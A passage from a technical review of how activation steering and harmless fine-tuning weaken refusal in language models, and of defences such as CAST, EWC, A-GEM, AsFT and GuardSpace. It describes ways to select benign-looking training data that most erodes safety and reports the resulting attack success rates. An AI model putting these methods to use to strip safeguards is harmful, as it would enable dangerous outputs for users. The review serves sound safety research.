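and then restored the vector's original length. The search favoured refusals of harmful requests under two constraints. The output on prompts about the steered behaviour had to stay close to the output with the original vector, and refusals of harmless requests were not to rise. The table gives the average attack success rate, with the worst combination of behaviour and attack in brackets:

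| Steering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| CAST | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

CAST removed almost all of the average increase in Llama and more than all of it in the Qwen models. The repaired vectors kept 105%, 88% and 113% of the intended effect in the three models, in table order. False refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose by at most about three percentage points over the unsteered model.

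Li and Kasneci found r̂ using only the fixed templates and weak steering, but attack success also stayed within five points of the unsteered level, or below it, against the adaptive attacks and at three or more times that steering strength.

### Why removing the refusal direction was not enough

Removing the refusal direction undid less than a sixth of the average increase in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, and less than half in Qwen2.5-14B. One reason is that the refusal direction, which is computed from average activations, can differ from the gradient of the log-odds of refusing. Suppose that gradient is (1, 1) and the refusal direction is (1, 0). A steering vector of (−0.5, −0.5) lowers the log-odds by 1. Removing its component along the refusal direction leaves (0, −0.5), which still lowers them by 0.5. Refusal can also depend on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found.

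Li and Kasneci conclude that the damage comes from a separable component of the steering vector. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, because removing a freely chosen direction can also add a component that the original vector lacked. For example, removing the direction (1, −1)/√2 from the vector (1, 0) leaves (0.5, 0.5), which has a new upward component. With the right r̂, removal can turn a vector to any direction less than 90 degrees away. CAST may therefore have added a push towards refusal as well as removing a push against it, which would explain why the steered Qwen models resisted attacks better than the unsteered ones.

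Because of the same geometry, any vector that results from removing several directions can also result from removing a single well-chosen one. Comparing results for different numbers of removed directions therefore shows how well the search worked in each case, not how many directions carry refusal. For power-seeking in Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions lowered attack success to 8.7 points below the unsteered model, compared with 6.8 points for removing one, but kept less than half of the intended effect. Removing four or eight directions gave no clear benefit.

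The experiment does establish that another vector can have nearly the same intended effect and leave refusal largely intact. The local theory makes this likely on a single prompt, where a push leaves refusal unchanged if it is perpendicular to the gradient of refusal. In thousands of dimensions, some such push can still achieve the target gain unless the gradients of refusal and the target behaviour are parallel. It is less obvious that one vector should work across many prompts, attacks and strengths, so the result is good evidence that refusal is at least partly separable from the three steered behaviours in the activations.

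The separation still depends on the constraints. When Li and Kasneci steered Llama towards corrigibility without limiting false refusals, false refusals rose by 13 percentage points. When they dropped only the constraint on the intended effect, the model became less corrigible than before steering. With neither constraint, false refusals rose by 50 points, but attack success was only about two points lower than with the full method.

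### Large pushes

Li and Kasneci could use strong steering because they measured its effects directly. The Fisher formula is reliable only near the starting point, which is a particular problem for a model that almost always refuses. Suppose such a model refuses with probability 0.999, and steering lowers this to 0.5 without changing anything else. The formula predicts a divergence of 0.024 nats, but the true value is 0.69, nearly 30 times as much. The formula makes the model look insensitive because it extrapolates from weak steering, which hardly changes a near-certain refusal.

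The predicted savings also become less accurate as pushes grow. When Picozzi increased the target effect tenfold, the measured saving fell from 92% to 76% of the prediction. Part of the error comes from the later layers, which do not respond linearly. In a small test on Pythia-410M, including their curvature in the correction reduced its error to about a twentieth.

The corrected push may still point in a useful direction when it is too long for the predicted cost to be accurate. Wang and colleagues tested this in a small artificial model where they could compute the best direction exactly. Their pushes were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the distance over which they could guarantee that the cost formula was accurate, but the corrected direction still had a cosine of at least 0.997 with the best one. The guarantee is a worst-case bound, so the formula may still have been partly accurate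 for these longer pushes. The method may also work less well in a real model.

Another option is to take many small steps and recompute G and q after each. Picozzi did this on 216 prompts, limiting each step to 0.02 nats. Plain pushes needed a total change, summed over the steps, about 11 to 127 times as large as corrected ones did. But the largest total effect was a change of 0.4 in the log-odds. That would lower a 95.3% refusal rate only to 93.1%, and lowering it to 12% would take a change of 5.

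Strong steering can also have effects that no linear formula can describe. If adding a small steering vector makes refusal less likely, subtracting it should make refusal more likely. The Qwen models mostly behaved this way in Li and Kasneci's tests. In Llama, however, the success rate of attacks that tell the model not to use refusal phrases rose by 26.5 points when Li and Kasneci added the steering vectors and by 6.8 points when they subtracted them. These figures are averages over three behaviours, so some vectors may have weakened refusal only when added and others only when subtracted. The unsteered model refused nearly everything, so attack success had little room to fall in the other direction. Separate results for each vector, starting from very small strengths, would show whether the response is nonlinear.

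## Why ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusal

Training a model on harmless data can make it more likely to answer dangerous requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that one pass through Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the rate of harmful replies from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Dolly, a similar dataset, had a slightly smaller effect. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful replies.

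This is puzzling if refusal depends on a few directions. Suppose ten directions control refusal in a model with a billion weights. A random change to the weights puts on average only 10/1,000,000,000 of its squared length into those ten. For a random change of length s in a model with n weights, Springer and colleagues prove that the average harm, measured as KL divergence on the prompts that matter for safety, is about

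s² Tr(F) / 2n

where Tr(F) is the sum of the Fisher eigenvalues. If each of the ten directions has a curvature of 100, a random step of length 1 does 0.0000005 nats of harm on average. The quadratic formula gives 50 nats for the same step along one of the ten. Harmless training must therefore move the weights in directions that are far from random. Researchers disagree about whether it does so from the first step or only later.

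### Overlap from the first step

The simplest explanation is that some harmless examples push against refusal immediately. A gradient step of size η on one example lowers the loss on another by about η times the inner product of their gradients. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used this to rank harmless examples by

g · g_harm − g · g_safe

where g is the example's gradient, g_harm is the average gradient for harmful requests with compliant answers, and g_safe is the average for the same requests with safe answers. Ten harmful requests were enough to compute the averages. A high score means that training on the example should make compliance more likely and refusal less likely, which researchers call gradient conflict.

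He and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 Alpaca examples at a time. The attack success rate was 66.5% after training on the highest-ranked examples, 13.0% after random ones and 3.8% after the lowest-ranked. Many of the highest-ranked examples were just lists or maths questions, yet the attack success rate was about the same as after training on 100 openly harmful examples (65.8%).

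*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a more direct test. It keeps the harmless answers to 100 Alpaca prompts but rewrites the prompts so that the model is increasingly likely to refuse them. Before training, the model refused 6% of the mildest rewrites and 88% of the strongest. The more often it had refused a set of prompts, the more harmful it became after training on that set. Training on the original prompts with the same answers barely changed its harmfulness score, from 1.01 to 1.00, so 100 ordinary examples don't always do damage. Training a model to answer what it would have refused evidently carries over to other requests.

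Guo and colleagues argue that gradient conflict affects how much fine-tuning weakens refusal, but that refusal can weaken without it. They fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples least similar to harmful training data. Attack success still reached 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Guo et al.'s first ranking used only similarity to the harmful gradient. He et al. had already tried that method, and fine-tuning on their lowest-ranked examples produced an attack success rate of 53.1%. The rate fell to 3.8% only when they also took the safe gradient into account. Guo et al. also ranked examples by how unusual their gradients were, and the lowest-ranked examples produced attack success rates of 62% to 71%. But an example can have a fairly typical gradient and still weaken refusal.

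The choice of examples also matters in newer models. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored each example by how far one gradient step on it moved the weights towards a model trained on harmful replies rather than one trained to be safe. They sorted Dolly into groups by score and fine-tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples from each. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attack success was 79.8% after training on the riskiest group and 4.7% after training on the safest. In Qwen3-8B, the rates were 71.3% and 2.6%. The ranking by He and colleagues was less reliable in these tests. On Qwen3-8B, the Dolly group it rated riskiest did the least damage.

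These results show that gradient overlap predicts much of the damage, but they don't show that the overlap is present at the start of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues chose which weights to use when computing their scores, including weights from partway through fine-tuning, when safety was changing quickly. When they used less sensitive weights, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the riskiest group produced an attack success rate of only 38.4%. An example's effect on refusal therefore seems to depend on how far training has gone.

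### How a curved path can reach refusal

Springer and colleagues propose a mechanism by which fine-tuning weakens refusal even if the first training step doesn't change it. The mechanism requires that refusal depends on a few stiff directions (low-rank sensitivity), that the first gradient of the new task is almost perpendicular to them (initial orthogonality), and that the gradient turns towards them as training proceeds (curvature coupling).

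They treat training as smooth motion down the gradient g of the fine-tuning loss. After a short time t, which corresponds to the number of steps times the learning rate, the weights have moved by about

−t g + ½ t² H g

where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights. The product Hg measures how the gradient changes as the weights move along it. Because of initial orthogonality, the first term has almost no component along the stiff directions for refusal. If the second term does have one, the drift into those directions grows as t². Harm grows as the square of the drift, or t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the drift by 4 and the harm by 16.

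A toy model has two weights, x and y, which both start at zero. Its refusal loss has a curvature of 100 along x and none along y, and its fine-tuning loss is −y + xy. At first, only raising y lowers the fine-tuning loss, so the first step does not affect refusal. Once y is positive, the xy term means that lowering x also reduces the loss. After time t, y is about t and x is about −t²/2. The refusal loss therefore rises by about ½ × 100 × (t²/2)², which is 0.00125 nats at t = 0.1 and 0.02 nats at t = 0.2. The first gradient has no overlap with refusal, so a defence that only removed such overlap from it would make no difference here.

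### What the proof leaves open

Springer and colleagues' proof does not establish their conclusion that safety must degrade whenever the three conditions hold. It shows that the harm is at least a term in t⁴ minus an error that can be as large as t³. When t is small, this error can exceed the t⁴ term, so the bound does not rule out zero harm.

A small change to the example shows this gap. Suppose refusal depends on x + y²/2 instead of x alone. The curvatures at the starting point stay the same, so all three conditions still hold. But x falls by about t²/2 while y²/2 rises by about the same amount, so the changes nearly cancel and the harm grows only as t⁸. Fine-tuning can plausibly damage refusal through curvature coupling, but the coupling doesn't make the damage inevitable.

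The fourth-power law also holds for only part of training. Any small overlap between the first gradient and the stiff directions causes drift proportional to t, which is larger than t² at the very start. Later, the weights move too far for the approximations to hold. The theory also assumes that the starting model matches the ideal distribution of replies and that training is smooth, whereas real training takes finite steps on small batches. An appendix extends the theory to stiff directions that rotate during training, but the result then holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

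Springer and colleagues do not measure the coupling strength, and they do not test the exponent by tracking harm over time in their main experiments or appendices. They say that computing H would take too much computation. However, the theory needs only the product Hg, which can be estimated from two gradients, one at the starting weights and one after a small step along g. Measuring the component of Hg along the leading Fisher directions would test the third condition directly.

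Growth proportional to t⁴ would not by itself confirm the theory, because steady movement in a straight line could produce the same law. In the two-exponential example from an earlier section, the divergence grew as the fourth power of distance along a direction with zero curvature. The expected exponent also depends on how harm is measured. For a small drift, the log-odds of refusing change in proportion to the drift rather than its square, so doubling the training time should multiply that change by 4 instead of 16.

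### Harmfulness and overlap scores

Springer and colleagues did test parts of the theory on two small chat models. The steep Fisher spectra they measured on 100 safe replies fit the first condition. To compute them, they compressed every gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection. They then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and had a language model rate the harmfulness of replies to 520 dangerous requests from 1 to 5:

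| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 high-conflict Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
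| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests, answered | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Full fine-tuning on 100 maths problems raised the harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42 in Qwen but only from 1.11 to 1.38 in Llama. The learning rate was twice as high for Qwen, which may explain part of the difference. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but LoRA training on summaries or maths left Llama's score essentially unchanged.

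To test whether geometry predicts these differences, they computed an overlap score, dᵀFd, from the compressed weight change d and Fisher matrix F. This score is twice the harm that the local formula predicts. In full fine-tuning, it was high for bad advice and openly harmful data, and much lower for the harmless datasets. But it failed to predict the damage from the high-conflict Alpaca examples, which did about as much damage as the bad advice but scored no higher than clearly harmless data. This was the most important test, because anyone reading the other datasets could have guessed which ones were dangerous.

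Springer and colleagues suggest that the random projection may be part of the problem. A hundred gradients span at most 100 of the 4,096 compressed dimensions, so even a random weight change has about 2.4% of its squared length in that span. In an uncompressed matrix of 25 million weights, the share would be 0.0004%. When the real overlap is small, the score may mostly reflect the size of the weight change. Comparing each score with the squared length of the change would show whether the change's direction matters.

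With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA may strengthen the curvature coupling, which the score does not capture. But they computed the score from the total weight change over training, so it already includes any drift the coupling caused. They also suggest using the score to assess a dataset before training on it, but this is not possible because the score requires the weight change that training produces.

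### Sharpening in the last layers

Guo and colleagues propose instead that the curvature itself changes during fine-tuning. They found that extra safety training had lowered the largest eigenvalue for refusal about a hundredfold in most layers. They then fine-tuned this safer Llama model on 100 Alpaca examples. In the last layer's final feed-forward matrix, the largest eigenvalue for refusal rose 11.2-fold, while the middle layers became even flatter. As a control, they trained another copy of the model on science questions before the same fine-tuning. Its largest eigenvalue for science questions rose only 1.2-fold in the last layer.

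They conclude that safety training mainly teaches a model to route its internal representation of a harmful request to a refusal. Fine-tuning makes the last part of this route sharply curved, so small updates disrupt it. The route is specific to refusal, which would explain why other abilities suffer less.

Attack success rose from zero to 85.7% in a Llama model that had received extra safety training on 256 examples, and from zero to 59.6% in one trained on about 10,000. In a version aligned by direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, it rose from zero to 67%.

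The contrast with other abilities is less clear. On MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, the original Llama model fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost almost a third of its advantage over guessing. Qwen2.5-7B fits the account better, because it lost about a tenth of its advantage over guessing while its attack success rate rose from 7% to 64%.

The sharpening may result from the loss of refusal instead of causing it. Guo and colleagues computed the curvature on fixed refusals, and this measure rises automatically when those refusals become less likely. In the two-reply model from the section on measuring curvature, a drop in the refusal rate from 80% to 33% would produce an 11-fold rise. That effect alone can't explain why the middle layers became flatter, so something more specific probably happens too. But Guo and colleagues measured the model only before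 and after fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the sharpening or the loss of refusal came first. High curvature also does no harm unless the weights move, and they don't report how far the weights moved along the stiff directions.

### Whether the refusal signal survives

Guo and colleagues looked for traces of refusal inside the fine-tuned model by converting the activations after each layer directly into token scores. They compared the highest score among words typical of refusals with the highest among words typical of compliance. The refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. *DataShield* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that harmless fine-tuning mainly makes a model more compliant, and treats compliance separately from the model's perception of harm.

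Guo and colleagues then copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the position where the reply begins. Copying the activations after the last layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's margin between refusal and compliance. They take this as causal evidence that the last layer controls the switch. But the model computes its next-token probabilities directly from these activations, so copying them is almost the same as copying the safe model's answer. The result would be close to 100% whichever layers fine-tuning had damaged. Restoring only the last layer's original weights would be a better test.

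Repairing the models took little data. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Without any further training, starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. Guo and colleagues argue that such small interventions could not have taught the models to recognise harm, so the models must still have had that ability.

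This is plausible, but the experiments don't rule out a simpler explanation. Any fluent model that starts with an apology is likely to continue with a refusal, whether or not it recognises that the request is dangerous. The repaired models may also have learned to refuse harmless requests, which the multiple-choice tests used by Guo and colleagues would not reveal. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples had left the two Llama models that had been given extra safety training at only 28% and 31% on MMLU, close to guessing. If 50 examples can restore refusal even in models this damaged, a quick repair is weak evidence of how much understanding has survived.

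### LoRA and sharpness-aware training

If sharpening causes the damage, training methods that limit it should help. Guo and colleagues tried LoRA and adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM). ASAM computes each gradient at a nearby point where the training loss is higher. This favours regions where the loss is flat. The table gives attack success rates (%) after fine-tuning on 100 and 5,000 Alpaca examples:

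| Model and extra safety examples | Before | Full, 100 | LoRA, 100 | ASAM, 100 | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 5,000 | ASAM, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 63.3 | 71.2 | 44.8 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 77.6 | 74.8 | 58.8 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, about 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 42.1 | 67.6 | 31.2 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 32.7 | 57.9 | 9.1 | 60.3 |
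| Qwen2.5-7B, 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 18.7 | 69.4 | 21.2 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, about 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 24.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 | 34.2 |

LoRA protected refusal well with 100 fine-tuning examples but less well with 5,000. ASAM helped more in Qwen than in Llama. Guo and colleagues attribute both effects to reduced sharpness near the output, but they don't report curvature for these runs. ASAM flattens the loss on the new task, but the curvature for refusal could still be high.

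LoRA may have protected refusal simply because it changed the models less. It kept the original Llama model at 68.2% on MMLU after training on 100 examples, compared with 55.0% for full fine-tuning. Without a measure of how well each method learned the Alpaca data, it's hard to know whether LoRA protects refusal better than full fine-tuning for the same amount of learning. LoRA doesn't always offer more protection, since in experiments by Springer and colleagues, training on maths problems with LoRA made Qwen3-1.7B slightly more harmful than full fine-tuning did.

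### Why refusal can fail suddenly

Springer and colleagues use the fourth-power law to explain sudden losses of refusal, but steady drift can look sudden too. Suppose a model starts with a refusal logit of 7, so it refuses 99.9% of the time, and each training step lowers the logit by 1. It still refuses 95% of the time after four steps, but 50% after seven and 12% after nine.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) derive the same pattern in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They show that a small training step changes the probability p of a safe reply by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), which is small while safe replies are almost certain. This change is generally proportional to the step size from the start, unlike the harm in Springer and colleagues' theory.

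Huang and colleagues also derive that safety training tends to reverse, and that this tendency should be stronger when the safe replies resemble one another. To test this, they trained models on safe replies ranging from a single fixed template to many different styles, then fine-tuned them on other data. Among models that started equally safe, those trained on more uniform replies lost their safety faster, even when the new data were just Alpaca. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure the forces in their theory, but the result supports the idea that training on uniform refusals makes safety more fragile.

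They also found that a model keeps a trace of its safety training after later training has undone the safe behaviour. Models with longer initial safety training relearned the behaviour faster, even though all the models were about equally safe when retraining began. This is better evidence that a trace survives than the quick repairs by Guo and colleagues, because the models being compared behaved alike but had different training histories.

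While training Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, Wang and colleagues tracked a safety score and how far the weights moved along the direction that training on harmful replies had produced. This distance grew from 0 to about 6 while the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The distance then grew more slowly, but the score dropped below 1. Two Llama models showed a similar pattern on Dolly.

Drift that is fastest at the start does not fit growth as t². This is not a direct test of the theory, however, because the harmful direction is not a leading Fisher direction. The harmful direction may also reflect much that is unrelated to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues found that weight changes from maths training and harmful training overlapped more than any other pair they compared. Measuring drift along a direction from another harmless dataset would show how much of the early movement is ordinary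 learning.

### Measurements that could separate the accounts

Springer and colleagues treat refusal as sharply curved before fine-tuning, and attribute the damage to drift into directions that were already stiff. Guo and colleagues find that safety training flattens refusal and that fine-tuning then sharpens it. Both could be partly right, because a model could be flat overall and still have most of its remaining curvature in a few directions. But they disagree about whether the starting model's Fisher matrix is enough to predict the damage.

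One training run could help settle this. Full fine-tuning with the settings from Guo and colleagues' experiments (100 examples, batches of 20 and five passes through the data) takes 25 steps, so researchers could save the weights after each one. For each saved model, they would calculate the harm predicted by the starting Fisher matrix, the actual divergence on new harmful requests, the current curvature and the log-odds of refusing. They should calculate both the starting and current curvature from replies sampled from the model, to avoid the problem with fixed refusals.

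If Springer and colleagues are right, movement along the original stiff directions should start near zero and grow as t², and the harm predicted from the starting matrix should match the actual harm while the changes are small. Gradient conflict would instead make this movement grow in proportion to t from the first step. If Guo and colleagues are right, the harm predicted from the starting matrix should be far too low, and curvature in the last layers should rise before the log-odds of refusing fall. If the curvature rose only afterwards, the sharpening would be an effect of weakened refusal rather than its cause.

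## Protecting refusal during ordinary fine-tuning

A developer who fine-tunes a model on maths problems usually wants to keep its refusals. If refusal depends on certain directions, the developer can penalise or block movement along them during training. The idea comes from continual learning, the study of how networks can learn one task after another without losing the earlier ones. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) applies it by treating refusal as the first task and the developer's data as the second.

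### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It trains on the new task but adds a penalty for moving each weight away from its old value:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, and Fᵢ is that weight's entry on the diagonal of the old task's Fisher matrix. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty works like a spring on each weight, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to the old task.

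*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a version of the penalty that uses the full matrix. It is proportional to ½dᵀFd, the local formula's prediction of how much the old behaviour will change. Researchers often use only the matrix's diagonal, which can miss the stiff directions entirely.

Take the two-weight model from the first section, with eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01. Suppose the new task would gain most from raising the first weight by 0.14 and leaving the second alone, and its loss is half the squared distance from that point. This move combines a step of 0.1 along the stiff direction with a step of 0.1 along the sloppy one. The results with λ = 1, and with a weaker diagonal penalty, are:

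| Penalty | Share of possible gain on new task | Change in old behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.5 nats |
| Full Fisher matrix | 51% | 0.0001 nats |
| Diagonal only | 4% | 0.0002 nats |
| Diagonal only, weakened | 51% | 0.045 nats |

With the full matrix, training raises the first weight by about 0.07 and lowers the second by about 0.07, so almost all the movement is along the sloppy direction. The diagonal entries are both 50.005, so the diagonal penalty restricts both directions equally. If it is weakened until the model learns as much as with the full matrix, the old behaviour changes over 400 times more. This is an extreme case, since the diagonal penalty works well when each stiff direction involves a single weight.

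Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a series of tasks in which a network classified handwritten digits with shuffled pixels. Penalising changes to all weights equally reduced forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the next task. With EWC, the network learned new tasks and forgot less of the earlier ones. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), published under the same title, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly impairs new learning.

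Kirkpatrick and colleagues also made random changes to the weights of a network that played an Atari game. The changes did less damage when they were smaller for weights with high Fisher values. But changing only weights that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher matrix, did just as much damage as these scaled changes. The researchers conclude that EWC is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

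### Testing EWC on refusal

Alssum and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that sounded dangerous. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on maths, film reviews or code, with no harmful data. The table gives the attack success rate followed by the score on the new task (both in %):

| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
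| No protection | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |

EWC was too weak to protect refusal during maths training, but it cut the code score by more than half. Either the weakness of EWC's diagonal approximation of the Fisher matrix or a poor choice of λ could explain these results.

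The other two methods keep some safety examples and use them throughout training. A-GEM computes the average gradient g_safe on these examples. If the gradient g of the new task conflicts with it, meaning that g·g_safe is negative, A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

g → g − (g·g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

A-GEM blocks only one direction per step, but it recomputes that direction as training goes on. DER stores the safe model's token scores on the safety examples and penalises any change in those scores. It measures the change in output directly, whereas EWC estimates it from curvature.

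DER needed few examples (250 for maths), but it made the model refuse more harmless requests that sounded dangerous. In runs with 10% harmful data mixed into the maths problems, the DER model refused 14.4% of these requests, compared with 1.3% for the unprotected model.

### Anchoring updates to the alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, describe a method that needs no safety examples. Like Ponkshe and colleagues, they start from the weight difference between the base model and the aligned version, which they call the alignment direction d. During fine-tuning, they split the weight change Δ into the part along d and the rest, and penalise the rest:

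L = L_task + λ‖Δ − d(d·Δ)/(d·d)‖²

Their reason is that the models stayed safe when moved much further along d than along a direction obtained by training on harmful replies. The safe distance along d was 13 times longer in Llama-2, 44 times in Qwen-2 and 67 times in Gemma-2. They call the region where a model stays safe a narrow safety basin.

In the standard test of AsFT, 10% of the 1,000 training examples were harmful and the rest were news articles to classify by topic. AsFT cut the share of unsafe replies from 17.6% to 4.0% in Llama-2 with no loss of accuracy. It cut the share from 49.2% to 5.2% in Qwen-2 but lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and from 32.0% to 6.0% in Gemma-2 but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. When all the training data were harmless, Llama-2 gave few unsafe replies even without AsFT, which reduced their share from 2.4% to 1.6%.

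The alignment direction may contribute little to these results. If d is a single direction in each weight matrix, as the description implies, the penalty leaves out only one direction among millions. Yang and colleagues found that harmful updates had a cosine of about 0.0006 with d, so only about 0.00004% of their squared length would go unpenalised. AsFT is then almost the same as penalising the size of the update equally in all directions.

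Yang and colleagues interpret the low cosine as a sign that harmful updates lie outside the alignment direction, but almost any two directions in such a large space are close to perpendicular. They also found that penalising only movement along d did not reduce harm, which is unsurprising because that movement is such a small part of the update. Their six baselines do not include the natural control, a plain penalty on the size of the update.

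A variant for models without a public base version uses harmful data to find harmful directions and restricts movement along those instead. Averaged over five dataset sizes, it reduced unsafe replies from 14.8% to 9.0%, about half the reduction from the main method, which lowered them to 3.2%.

### Blocking changes on harmful prompts

Another approach is to let the weights change only in ways that have no effect on harmful prompts. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* calls its version GuardSpace. It runs 520 harmful prompts through the model and collects the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix X. The eigenvectors of XXᵀ with eigenvalue zero are input patterns that these prompts never produce, and together they form the null space. GuardSpace builds a projection P onto this space and applies the LoRA update BA as BAP. Since PX = 0,

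(W + BAP)X = WX

and the layer's output on those prompts stays the same however B and A change. If harmful prompts only produced inputs along (1, 0), for example, an ordinary input of (3, 4) would reach the trainable part as (0, 4).

GuardSpace also starts training from the parts of the original weights that matter least on harmful prompts. This contributes much less than the projection. Without it, the share of unsafe replies rose only from 3.6% to 5.2%, compared with 52% without the projection. The table compares methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on maths, with unsafe replies followed by maths accuracy (both in %):

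| Method | Harmless data only | 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 8.8 / 24.6 | 56.0 / 23.8 |
| Safe LoRA | 8.8 / 24.6 | 36.0 / 23.6 |
| AsFT | 2.4 / 23.2 | 14.4 / 26.0 |
| GuardSpace | 2.8 / 26.0 | 3.6 / 28.0 |

According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Safe LoRA uses the same weight difference as AsFT, but only after training. If an update differs too much from its projection onto the alignment subspace, Safe LoRA replaces the update with the projection.

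GuardSpace and AsFT protect refusal about equally well when the training data is harmless, and most of GuardSpace's advantage appears only with harmful data. The accuracy figures are noisy, since both methods scored higher when harmful replies replaced a tenth of the maths problems.

The guarantee covers only the prompts used to build P, so protection on new requests depends on how well those prompts represent them. When P was built from 120 prompts, 24.8% of replies to new harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 4% to 6% when it was built from more than about 220. Eigenvalues are also rarely exactly zero in practice, so the projection needs a cut-off and lets through small changes.

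*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mathematics for the opposite purpose, to protect a model's general ability while training it to be safer. It defines the null space using 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, maths and code. In Llama-3-8B, attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 7.5% to 0.2%. Accuracy on school maths hardly changed (75.4% to 76.4%), but the win rate on an instruction-following test fell from 96.2% to 93.2%.

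They also prove that the projected gradient still points towards greater safety, but the proof does not establish how much of the gradient remains after projection. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of protected examples from 500 to 2,000, general ability improved but safety gains shrank, because the smaller null space left fewer directions for safety training.

### When protected directions go out of date

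Most of these methods choose what to protect before training starts, but the important directions may change as the weights move. The toy model from the previous section shows when this matters. In that model, training first raises y and then starts to lower x, the weight that controls refusal.

A fixed EWC penalty on x works well against this curvature-driven drift. With λ = 1, it reduces the harm at t = 0.2 from 0.02 nats to about 0.0002, because it resists movement along x even though the first gradient did not indicate any.

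The result is different in the variant where refusal depends on x + y²/2. Without protection, the changes in x and y²/2 nearly cancel. The fixed penalty becomes outdated because it holds x near zero while y²/2 keeps growing. This causes about 0.016 nats of harm, which is more than with no protection. The usual response is to recompute the stiff direction during training, which here would let x fall as y rises.

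GuardSpace is less exposed to this problem than its fixed projection suggests. An exact projection keeps the first layer's output unchanged on the harmful prompts that defined it, so the second layer receives the same input as before, and so on through the network. The projection therefore stays valid for those prompts. Small errors can still build up from layer to layer, and the guarantee doesn't cover new prompts. In a test over eight passes through the training data, attack success stayed close to zero with the projection but rose above 20% after six or seven passes without it.

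### A Fisher-weighted penalty for guard models

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, protect refusal with a penalty that they partly re-estimate during training. They studied guard models, which screen requests before they reach another model. Fine-tuning on 2,000 Alpaca examples reduced Granite Guardian's refusal rate from 85% to 0%. With the penalty, the rate after fine-tuning was 75%.

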